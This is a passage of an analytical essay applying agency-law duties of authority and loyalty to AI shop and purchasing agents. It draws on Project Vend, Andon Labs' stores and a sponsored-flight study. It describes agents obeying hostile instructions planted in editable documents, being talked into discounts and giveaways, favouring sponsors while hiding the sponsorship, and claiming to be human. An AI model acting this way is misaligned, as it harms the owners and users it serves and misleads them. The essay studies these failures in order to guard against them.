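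The agents could also change their own standing instructions, which OpenClaw keeps in files they can edit so that they can adjust their behavior through conversation. This is convenient for the owner, but a stranger who persuades an agent once could leave it with a permanent instruction. Cheong and colleagues cite a related case from the study, in which an agent followed hostile instructions in a governance document that an outsider could edit. It attacked other agents, removed users and sent unauthorized e-mails.

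Shapira and colleagues placed no restrictions on the agents' tools and gave some of them administrator rights. A business product with narrower permissions would have put less at risk. The agents also did not obey every request. The study records some that failed, including one for help with forging e-mails.

### Users who are not principals

AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave and whose instructions should prevail. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. No user or developer can override the hard rules at the top, and a developer's instructions rank above a user's. "Developer" here means a business that builds a product on the model, so for the shop it would be the platform or the owner. Under the October edition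 of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI has since revised, a model should obey both developers and users unless the request falls into certain categories that call for refusal or a safer answer.

Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models uses the word "principals" for Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and end users. The Decoder describes principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh.

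This vocabulary suits a chatbot, where the user is the person the product serves, better than it suits a shop. A customer who types into the shop's chat window will often be in the user role, so his messages are treated as instructions with some authority of their own, though in agency law he is a third party making requests.

The difference matters most when the owner's instructions don't cover a request. Her 10% limit outranks a customer's demand for half price under either scheme. But suppose he tells the agent to set aside the last ten items for him until next month, which her instructions don't address. A model that treats him as a user starts by presuming it should comply. A human manager would start from what the owner would want, and would probably refuse or ask for a deposit. OpenAI does tell its models to follow the spirit as well as the letter of higher-ranking instructions, so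 "run the shop at a profit" might lead a model to the same answer. An owner would do better to state in the system prompt that the people in the chat are customers and that the agent should judge their requests by her interests.

### What would have helped in the newsroom

To follow the legal rule, the product needs a separate channel that confirms the owner's identity before accepting her instructions, such as a settings page that requires a password and a code from her phone. Changes to prices, limits or permissions count only if they arrive through that channel. A message in the customer chat that claims to come from her has no more authority than any other customer's message.

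In the newsroom, such a channel would have given the agents a simple test for the forged documents. A real board could have used it to suspend the chief executive, so the agents could safely have ignored a document that turned up in Slack, and likewise the supposed policy against charging. But the channel only supplies a reliable signal, and a model can still be talked into acting without it. The channel also wouldn't have stopped the two-hour free-for-all, since Long didn't need to impersonate anyone for that. And if the owner sometimes gives instructions in the ordinary chat because it is quicker, the agent has to accept instructions there, and the channel no longer protects it.

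The second requirement is that nothing in a customer conversation can change the agent's authority. While dealing with customers, the agent can read but not edit its instructions, its price limits and the list of people who may approve exceptions. It may send the owner a proposal, such as a lunchtime promotion, but it follows the existing rules until she answers. This requirement reverses the OpenClaw arrangement. It would have prevented a false company policy from becoming a standing rule and kept the supervising agent's powers unchanged, however that agent interpreted the documents.

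It would have done little about the wine and the fish, because the agent already had the power to choose stock and customers talked it into choosing badly. A separate context window for each customer might have helped a little. In a channel that 70 people share, one person's successful request can stay in the text and make the next request look normal.

The third requirement is a set of checks outside the model. If the payment system had refused any price below cost, it would have blocked the free-for-all, the false policy and the forged suspension alike, without anyone having to judge who was telling the truth. (The machine would also have to stay locked until someone paid. In Anthropic's own office, where the shop sold from a fridge, an employee reported seeing people take things without paying.)

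Such checks have to be able to stop the agent. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 the newsroom agent could spend on its own. Either a person approved the order, in which case the human check failed too, or the limit was only an instruction that the model could be persuaded to ignore. Wilkins doesn't explain which. A cap in the payment service would have held the order until someone with authority approved it. It would not have stopped the agent from buying a cheap fish. To prevent that, the owner would need a list of permitted products.

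A supervising agent is not an outside check if it can be persuaded in the same ways as the agent it supervises. In its own offices, Anthropic found that the chief executive agent shared many of the shop agent's blind spots, which it attributed to both being the same underlying model. A different model might have different weaknesses, but it would still be reading text that customers had helped to write. The price check is safer because it only compares two numbers, so nobody's arguments can affect it.

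Outside checks also bring back the problem of identity. An owner who wants to clear old stock below cost must be able to lift the price floor, and the software must verify that the request comes from her. Without the authenticated channel, a forger could target the settings instead. None of these protections would stop a customer from persuading the agent to give every customer the full 10% discount.

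## The duty of loyalty when the customer is present and the owner is absent

An agent that gives every customer the full 10% discount has stayed within the owner's limits and has not obeyed an impostor. The owner could still fairly complain that it was working for the customers. Her complaint concerns the duty of loyalty in section 8.01 of the Restatement, which requires the agent to act for her benefit.

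### The general duty and the specific bans

Sections 8.02 to 8.05 apply the duty to situations in which human agents often go wrong. For a shop manager, they mean roughly this:

- Secret profit (8.02): he may not take a material benefit from an outsider for what he does in the job. If a wholesaler pays him $50 for each order, he owes that money to the owner, even if the wholesaler was the cheapest in town.
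- Acting for the other side (8.03): he may not deal with the owner as her opponent in a transaction, or on an opponent's behalf. He can't secretly buy her stock through a friend, for example.
- Competing (8.04): while he works for her, he may not compete with the shop or help its competitors. He may prepare to open his own shop after he leaves, for instance by looking at premises.
- Property and information (8.05): he may not use her property or confidential information for his own purposes or anyone else's. That covers lending the shop's van to a friend and telling a customer what the shop pays for its stock.

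The owner can consent to any of these things, provided the manager deals with her fairly and tells her the relevant facts. Cheong and colleagues add that an agent who serves several principals needs the informed consent of all of them.

The bans on secret profit and competition mostly concern agents with interests of their own. An AI business agent has no financial interests, although its developer or platform does. The bans on helping the other side and misusing information apply more easily to AI, because a human agent can break them without gaining anything. A manager who tells a customer the cost price as a favor has misused the owner's information even if he gets nothing in return.

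### What loyalty adds to authority

The general duty matters most in situations the owner's instructions don't cover. Sitkoff describes fiduciary duties as a way to fill such gaps. The parties write terms for situations that are likely and important enough to be worth the trouble, and the duty covers the rest.

Suppose the shop's owner had set no cap on discounts and had told her manager only to run the shop at a profit. He gives everyone 25% off. The $30 item now sells for $22.50, and the margin falls from $10 to $2.50. If the shop used to sell 40 a day, it made $400 over the cost of the goods. It now has to sell four times as many, 160 a day, to earn the same amount. A very successful promotion that raised sales to 60 a day would earn $150.

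In general, if an item has price p and cost c, a discount of d (written as a fraction) pays for itself only if sales grow by a factor of

(p − c) / (p(1 − d) − c).

For the shop's item, raising the discount from 10% to 25% raises the factor from about 1.43 to 4.

The manager may well have had authority for each sale. The price covered the cost of the item, shops often run promotions, and the owner had not forbidden this one. Whether he was loyal depends on why he ran the promotion. If he wanted to clear the shelves before a new model came out, he was acting for her benefit. If he honestly expected sales to quadruple, he was loyal but perhaps careless. If he only wanted to be popular with the customers, he was using her money for his own benefit.

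Authority and loyalty overlap here. Under section 2.02, an agent must read instructions in light of his fiduciary duty, so a manager who knows that the discount only makes him popular can't reasonably believe that the owner wants it, and he therefore also lacks authority to give it. The distinction is still useful to a designer because payment software can check a price against a limit, but the price alone doesn't show whether the sale was good for the owner.

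The same arithmetic applies to a single customer. If he would otherwise have walked out, selling to him at 25% off earns the shop $2.50 it would not have had. If he would have paid full price, the discount costs the shop $7.50. The policy breaks even only if three out of four people who get the discount would have left without it. Anyone can say "I'll go elsewhere", including a customer who would have paid full price.

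### Favoring the customer without a motive

Human agents usually favor the other side because they get something out of it, sometimes only an easier life. Cheong and colleagues call this third-party capture. Their examples are a real estate broker who favors a buyer who has promised future business and a lawyer who accommodates opposing counsel at the client's expense.

A language model gets no commission, but Cheong and colleagues argue that it can still end up serving an outsider through the same weaknesses that let strangers pass as the owner. They conclude that technical limitations can show up as disloyal behavior without any self-interested motive.

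The owner's absence probably makes this worse. The customer can thank the agent, complain, tell a sad story and ask again. The owner has only the few lines of instructions she wrote before she left, which stay the same however much the customer insists. A human manager in the same position also feels the pull of the customer in front of him, but he knows that the owner will be back on the first of the month and will check the till.

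That prospect does not restrain software. Cheong and colleagues write that, for an AI agent, a duty such as loyalty becomes "a design specification" that someone has to anticipate and encode. Desai and Riedl are more hopeful but reach a similar conclusion. They find that computer science's theory of agents omits loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both when training models to follow human values.

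"Disloyal" may not be the right word for an agent with no motive. Lawyers usually separate disloyalty from incompetence. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the English Court of Appeal said that a servant who loyally does his incompetent best is not unfaithful. The Restatement also puts the duty of care in its own section, 8.08. If disloyalty requires divided interests, a model that gives away stock is incompetent rather than disloyal.

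But calling the failure incompetence suggests that a more capable model will fix it, which may not be true. A model could become much better at arithmetic and still agree too readily with whoever is talking to it. Ordinary incompetence should also produce mistakes in both directions, with some prices too high and others too low. If an agent's mistakes mostly benefit the customer, a lack of skill probably isn't the cause.

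A tester can check this by giving the agent the same pricing decision twice, once with no customer present and once with a customer pleading for a discount. An agent that sets $30 both times has resisted the pressure. One that sets $22.50 both times doesn't understand the business. If it sets $30 without the customer and $22.50 with the customer, the conversation has changed its decision, and "captured" describes the agent better than "disloyal" or "incompetent".

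### Project Vend, first phase

Project Vend, the best-documented trial with a real shop, produced mistakes of both kinds. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and published the results of the first phase in June 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout.

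Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and talked to customers over Slack. It could also e-mail wholesalers, though Andon Labs answered the e-mails. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

It did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But customers talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

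Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them questioned this because "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", it called the point excellent. After more discussion it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. As in the example of the shop manager, the discount was a price cut for almost every customer. Claudius could apparently follow the objection when someone made it, but it didn't apply it when dealing with later customers.

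The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research, which Anthropic attributes partly to Claudius's zeal in responding to the customers' enthusiasm.

Other mistakes didn't benefit customers. Someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, so the shop missed a profit of about $85 before delivery and the customer didn't get the drink. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that employees could get it free from a refrigerator next to the shop. It raised a price in response to strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. For a while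 it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer for part of March 31 and April 1, 2025, which is worrying but not a failure of loyalty.

The business lost money. *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* (da Costa) puts the loss at $200 of an initial $1,000, though a short news item is weak support for an exact figure.

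Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. The company suggested stronger prompts and regular reflection on the shop's results and, in the longer term, training that rewards sound business decisions. The explanation fits the discounts well but doesn't account for the Irn-Bru episode, and the trial had no differently trained model for comparison.

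The customers were also unusual because they worked for the company running the trial and immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. A human shopkeeper might reasonably have thought that keeping the company's staff amused was part of the job.

Claudius's system prompt began "You are the owner of a vending machine", instructed it to generate profits, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt thus gave Claudius its own financial interest to protect, rather than somebody else's money to look after, and it still gave things away. Being warned of bankruptcy evidently doesn't affect a model the way the prospect of bankruptcy affects a person.

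### Project Vend, second phase

In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it had changed many things at once. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a system for tracking customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering something unusual. It still had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to check its purchases.

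Two more agents joined the business. One designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. The other was the chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set targets for Claudius and could approve or refuse its financial decisions. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

Its results improved considerably. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius became reliable at finding goods and pricing them above cost when customers acted in good faith. Anthropic counts a new procedure among the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer product requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its prompt made it check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both were more realistic.

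The chief executive was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

This makes the 80% figure look better than it is. On the shop's $30 item, a 25% discount gives up $7.50 of revenue. A full refund gives up $30, and if the customer keeps the item, the shop also loses the $20 it paid for it. An owner who watched only the discounts would have thought the problem nearly solved while the agents were making more expensive concessions. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

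It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic changed the tools and prompts during the same period and its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Some had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. One persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for his choice of name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to step in.

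Anthropic suspects that helpfulness training still caused many of the problems, and compares the models' decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. Together, the two phases suggest that better tools can fix much of the poor shopkeeping, but they give less reason to expect that such tools can stop customers who set out to exploit the agent.

### Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco

Later trials have used larger shops. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market on Union Street in San Francisco and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna's work includes purchasing, pricing, bookkeeping and scheduling staff.

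*KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German trade publication etailment, reports that just over $60,000 of the budget was left after about five months. Revenue had reached around $20,000, and the AI alone had cost about the same. It is hard to judge Luna's trading from these figures, because five months' rent ($37,500) nearly equals the fall in the budget and it is unclear which costs Andon Labs pays separately.

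Unlike Claudius, which charged too little, Luna reportedly mistakenly charged too much. A history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25 cost $48 in the shop. Shop Association, relying on a visit by *The New York Times*, mentions a $28 mug and a $10 bar of soap. The goods had no price tags because the founders wanted customers to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon.

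High prices and an empty shop are bad for the owner, but they don't suggest that Luna puts customers' interests ahead of the owner's. They don't show that Luna can resist pressure from customers either, since few people seem to have applied any. Resisting is much easier in a shop with two visitors an hour than in a Slack channel full of engineers who want free tungsten.

Luna was much more lenient with its staff. It gave no warning for 27 late arrivals, by etailment's count. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Even then, Andon Labs had to prompt Luna to look for its attendance policy, which Luna had written and then lost track of. In July, Luna recorded "no issue" after another employee warned of being half an hour late and then opened the shop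 91 minutes late.

Luna's leniency toward its employees resembles the leniency Claudius showed its customers. Employees are not adverse parties in the way that a customer haggling over a price is, but they talk to Luna every day. Luna was lenient partly because the rule was no longer in its context window. A policy that an agent writes for itself helps the owner only if the product puts it back into the context window when it applies, in this case when an employee is late.

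Sources also disagree about how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes most daily decisions, including pricing, without human input. The SFGate reporter says that people still have to rubber-stamp its decisions. News Anyway describes a middle arrangement, in which a separate system compares Luna's behavior with its system prompt and alerts Andon Labs staff when Luna breaks a rule. Such a system could catch a forbidden discount, but it would be less likely to notice an allowed price that nobody will pay.

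The owner's interest in this shop is also unusual. Observer reports that the founders are using it to find out what AI can and can't handle, rather than for the retail margins. Instructive failures might suit them better than modest profits, even though they told Luna to make a profit.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm shows that an AI agent can be incompetent even when no customer is involved. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays a story that the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Nobody had talked Mona into any of this, so training it to resist persuasion would not have helped.

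Some retailers use AI for pricing without letting it talk to customers. *AI tools help brands curb Black Friday deals, from clothes to skincare* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes software that predicts demand from sales, stock levels and competitors' prices. One supplier's software recommended that a beauty brand cut a planned discount from 40% to 30%. These claims come from the firms that sell the tools, so it is uncertain whether profits rose. The contrast with Claudius is still suggestive, because software that calculates prices from sales figures never has to deal with a disappointed customer.

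### What the product needs

The agent's objective must first name the owner and state what would benefit her. "Run the shop at a profit" is too vague. It would be better to tell the agent to maximize her monthly profit after discounts, refunds, credits and gifts, and to value goodwill only so far as it brings customers back to pay. She may have other goals, such as keeping her elderly regulars even if it loses her $100 a month. If so, she should write that down, because otherwise the agent can't tell whether its generosity reflects her wishes. An instruction to pursue profit also needs limits on how the agent may treat outsiders. According to etailment, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

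The record of the agent's decisions should also justify each concession by what the owner gets in return. An acceptable reason would be "He will take ten items today at $27," which the checkout can verify. "The customer was unhappy" is not enough. For a general promotion, the record should state the expected rise in sales, so that software can compare it with the actual rise after a few days and end the promotion if it falls short. These checks matter more than how the reason is worded, because a model can always produce a plausible one.

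Discounts, refunds, credits and free goods should go into the same record, with one limit on their total value. Otherwise the agent may replace cheap concessions with expensive ones, as happened in the second phase of Project Vend. The owner would still need an exception for refunds required by law or her own returns policy.

The product also has to keep the owner's costs and reserve price (the lowest price she would accept) confidential. A customer who learns that an item cost her $20 will start bargaining from that figure. The agent needs some cost information to avoid selling at a loss, and Anthropic gave it to Claudius for that reason. But anything in the context window can end up in a reply. The pricing tool that issues the shop's quotations can hold these figures instead, so the agent talking to customers sees only the price it may offer.

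Even that tool can reveal the reserve price. Suppose it answers yes or no to any offer, and the customer knows only that the reserve is a whole number of dollars from $20 to $30. If he starts in the middle and halves the range each time, he needs at most four answers to find it among the 11 possibilities. The tool should therefore give each customer one price, or very few, and not change its price because he asks again. It should also recognize a customer who opens a new chat, which is harder.

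The last requirement is to test the agent with customers who don't give up. The free-for-all in the newsroom took about 140 messages, so that agent would have passed a test that stopped after five polite requests. A tester can run many simulated conversations with the same product and stock, and vary only how long and how hard the customer pushes. The agent may lower the price for a customer who offers to buy ten items, because the owner gains something, but not because the customer has sent his thirtieth message. The test also needs to cover refunds and gifts. It should include some profitable offers, since otherwise an agent that refuses everybody would get a perfect score.

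It is also getting easier for customers to be persistent. Radar Digital's *Chinese store calls for end to repetitive negotiations with Qwen AI* reports that a shop in China asked its customers to stop using Alibaba's Qwen assistant to bargain repeatedly, because the requests were overloading its customer service. A program can keep asking for a discount long after a person would get bored. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which language models negotiated with each other, and routinely failed to get good results for their users or departed from the users' constraints. The simulated customers should therefore include software that bargains on a customer's behalf.

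Testing the agent once before launch will not be enough, because the owner's products and the model will both change. Desai and Riedl mention a founder who used AI tools to set up a commerce site and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honored them, and he kept testing it to prevent more mistakes. An owner who is away for the month can't do that, so the platform would have to run the tests for her and stop the agent from granting concessions if the results get worse.

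## Loyalty when developers and platforms have interests of their own

The platform that runs those tests may also earn money from the suppliers the agent buys from. When a human manager takes a wholesaler's money, a court can ask whether he put his principal first, because it is clear who his principal is. An AI business agent is harder to judge this way, since several companies have shaped its decisions before the owner gives it her first instruction.

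### Who steers the agent

Suppose the shop's agent has to choose between two wholesalers. The developer's training may have biased the model toward well-known names. The platform can use the system prompt to tell the model to prefer one of the two. The company behind the product-search tool decides which offers the model sees and in what order. The owner told the agent to run the shop at a profit, and she may not know about any of these other influences.

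Cheong and colleagues argue that this breaks the two-party structure agency law relies on. In their account, none of the companies involved fits the legal role of agent by itself, and the user has no contract with most of them. They add that the user can't observe or change any of the parts that give these companies control. That is slightly overstated for a shop owner, who writes some of the system prompt but usually can't read the rest.

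Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals." She describes their influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, and argues that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with it but should be adapted rather than abandoned. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* credits Lee with coining the term, but Stocker and Lehr (2025) had used it three months earlier, in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, with a broader meaning that includes advertisers.

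The word "principal" in "shadow principal" is a little misleading, because a principal controls the agent and pays for what it orders. A shadow principal has some of the control, but the wholesaler still bills the shop.

### A purchase within the limit

Riedl and Desai give the example of a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller.

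The buyer sees no reason to complain, because she got what she asked for and paid $50 less than her $500 limit. Only the agent saw the $425 offer, so she can't tell that anything was wrong. Her bank won't notice either, since a $500 spending cap would allow either purchase.

Under agency law, the buyer has lost $25, because her limit is only the most she will pay and any saving below it belongs to her. Riedl and Desai make the same point with a human agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full amount and keeps the difference. The principal gets her widgets at the price she expected, but the agent has still taken $1,000 from her. In the $450 purchase, the $25 goes to the seller, who presumably passes some of it to the platform, but the buyer loses it either way.

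Riedl and Desai use the example to show that training a model to be helpful and harmless isn't enough. The agent helped and did no visible harm.

Real purchases are rarely this simple, because the more expensive seller may deliver sooner or accept returns. A tester can account for this by running the same purchase with and without the platform's deal. If the agent chooses the $450 seller both times, it may have a good reason, but if it switches to the $425 seller when the deal is removed, the deal explains the original choice.

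### Sponsored flights in 23 models

The best evidence on how models respond to such deals comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, who tested 23 models from seven families. Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website, and a customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The system prompt asked the model to favor certain sponsoring airlines but did not order it to. The model then had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and the other between $500 and $699. (The paper's abstract calls the sponsored option "almost twice as expensive", but the midpoints of these ranges give a ratio of about 2.25.)

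The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The newer models differed widely:

| Model | Share of trials in which it recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

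The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. On average, they recommended it 64% of the time to people such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, and 49% of the time to people such as warehouse workers. Letting a model reason before it answered tended to widen this gap. The sponsored flight cost more but was otherwise much like the alternative, so a surgeon got little for the extra money, even if a loyal agent might fairly assume that she cares less about price.

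In a further test, the researchers told the models how much commission the website would earn (1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price) and how much money the customer had. They modeled the probability of a sponsored recommendation as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α + β(c − s)/w + γrs.

Here, s is the price of the sponsored flight, c the price of the cheaper one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. α measures a model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the customer's extra cost and γ its sensitivity to the website's commission. Most models had a high α and responded to the customer's extra cost, but less consistently to the commission. On a $1,350 ticket, the commission ranged from $13.50 to $270, a difference that would matter a great deal to a human broker. The models seem to have favored sponsors mainly because the prompt asked them to. Wu and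 colleagues caution that some models recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly make them recommend it more often.

In another experiment, closer to what an owner would worry about, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. Every model did so at least some of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the lowest rate in the table above, hid the sponsorship in at least 95% of these cases. A model that chooses well for the customer evidently may not tell her about the conflict, so researchers can learn little about one behavior by testing the other.

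Ten of the models also served customers who were short of money, under a prompt to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lenders, while the other nine did so at least 60% of the time.

The assistant in the flight tests worked for the website, like a salesperson in a store, who doesn't normally owe the customer a duty of loyalty and may push the brand the store wants to sell. Riedl and Desai draw the same line. They see nothing wrong with an example from OpenAI's rules of February 2025, in which an assistant representing a seller politely declines to discuss a competitor's product. The same answer would be a breach if it came from an assistant that a platform offers as the shopper's own helper. The flight study therefore doesn't show 23 disloyal agents, but it does show that most of these models put a sponsor first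 when given a one-sentence instruction to do so in the system prompt. A platform could put the same instruction in the prompt of the shop's purchasing agent.

An owner might try to counter the platform's instruction with one of her own. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A follow-up, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), had better results with requests from the user. The strongest of four such requests cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. As the title suggests, asking for a table of the options is a good defense, but it works for a shopper who is there to read the table. An absent owner would have to require the table every time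 and read it later, and it would still omit any offer that the search tool had left out.

### Consent to a conflict

Between people, a principal can consent to a conflict of interest if the agent deals fairly with her and tells her the relevant facts. Under Section 8.06 of the Restatement, a fact is relevant if it would reasonably affect her judgment. Her consent must also cover either a specific act or a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the work.

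A manager might tell the owner, "This wholesaler pays me 4% of whatever we order, and the one across town charges fifty cents less." If the owner agrees to that, perhaps because it lets her pay him a lower wage, he can keep the commission. He can't rely on having told her three years ago that he sometimes gets "benefits from the trade".

Many platforms will be tempted to rely on something close to that remark. A sentence in the terms of service such as "we may receive compensation from partners" doesn't name the partner, the rate or the effect on the agent's choices. Under section 8.06, an owner who clicks "accept" on those terms has not agreed to pay $450 for a $425 item. The agent can't agree for her either. An AI business agent that signs up for a new search tool will probably accept the tool's terms itself. If those terms disclose a commission, only the agent has read the disclosure,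 and the agent is what the commission is meant to influence.

### The same model on both sides of a sale

An agent may represent both parties to a deal if both give informed consent, despite section 8.03's ban on acting for the other side. In this arrangement, called dual agency, one broker might represent both the buyer and the seller of a house. Under section 8.06, the broker must tell each client that it also represents the other, and must deal fairly with both. But neither client has an agent working only for them. Once the broker knows the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest, any advice on what to offer helps one client at the other's expense.

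Now suppose the wholesaler also uses an AI agent to sell its goods, and both its agent and the shop's run on the same developer's model. This usually isn't dual agency, though it looks like it, because the two systems have separate instructions and context windows, and neither can see the other's limits. They resemble two negotiators who took the same course. The developer may not know that the sale is happening.

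The shared model still creates some problems that two negotiators would not have. The wholesaler can run a thousand simulated negotiations with it to find the argument that most often raises the price, then use it on the shop. The shop could do the same, but the wholesaler has more orders over which to spread the cost. Stocker and Lehr worry about this sort of imbalance when they ask whose bots will be better once consumers' "buy-bots" meet vendors' "sell-bots". The developer may also have commercial reasons to want one side to do better, if that side is a much larger customer.

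A platform that runs both agents is much closer to the human broker. It holds both system prompts and perhaps both reserve prices. Suppose a shop orders 20 items, the wholesaler would accept $18 an item, and the shop would pay up to $22. Any total from $360 to $440 would suit both sides. If the wholesaler pays the platform 4% of each order, the platform earns $14.40 at the lowest price and $17.60 at the highest. The highest price costs the shop $80 more and earns the platform only $3.20 more, but the platform gains that on every such order, and the shop's owner sees only a price within her limit.

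A platform whose agents represent both businesses in a negotiation should tell each business that it serves the other, and get their consent before the agents negotiate. It should also keep each side's limits from the other side's agent, including any limits stored in shared memory or in data the platform uses to improve its product. To check for bias, a tester can give a larger and a smaller test client the same limits, have them negotiate, and then swap their roles. If the larger client does better as both buyer and seller, the platform isn't treating them alike.

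### Stanford's proposal for a duty on companies

In August 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence published a proposal for turning these ideas into law. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that the companies that train and deploy AI agents should owe users a duty of loyalty. They put the duty on the companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay a judgment. (How those companies should share liability is a separate matter.)

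They propose at least four obligations:

- Developers and deployers disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as referral fees or revenue sharing.
- They don't steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests.
- They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
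- They get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before actions in sensitive fields such as finance.

The paper includes the second obligation on the grounds that disclosure isn't enough. Disclosure helps someone who has the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, but an agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected. The third obligation would also matter to the shop. A platform with agents in 200 shops knows what all of them pay for stock, and a wholesaler would find that information valuable.

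Amazon is their main example of the temptation. Its "Buy for Me" agent, introduced in April 2025, buys goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. The authors point out that Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in the app and steer them toward its advertising partners, and that it doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. They don't claim to have caught Amazon steering anyone.

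Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own, since agency requires the principal to control the agent directly. That overstates the common-law test, which requires a right of control, not constant direction. A firm running a purchasing assistant might therefore still be its customers' agent, as Stern and Greenwood suggest. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, would make a company's duties depend partly on how its system presents itself. Under that approach, a platform that advertises "your own buyer" would find it harder to deny the duty than one that sells a price-comparison tool.

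But a statute would give more certainty. The paper also calls for regulators to be involved, because private lawsuits would rarely work. Few people will sue over $25 that they don't know they lost. If a platform does this to 100,000 buyers, though, they lose $2.5 million in total.

The proposal might do little for the shop owner at first, because it concerns agents in consumer settings and would start with fields such as healthcare and finance. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner put forward in June 2026, would forbid an agent from benefiting its provider at the user's expense, but it is also about consumers. The shop owner is buying 24 items for resale, so she is not a consumer, even though she is no more able than a consumer to read the platform's system prompt. For now, she would have to get these protections from her contract with the platform.

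### Loyalty and safety limits

A duty of undivided loyalty seems too broad. Suppose the shop may lawfully sell fireworks, but the developer has trained its model not to arrange such sales. The owner wants the profit, and a loyal human manager would take the order. If the agent may serve only her wishes, the developer's restriction looks like a breach, and so does every other safety limit that goes further than the law. Riedl and Desai propose training agents to be loyal except where an action would violate the law, but selling the fireworks is lawful, so that exception doesn't apply.

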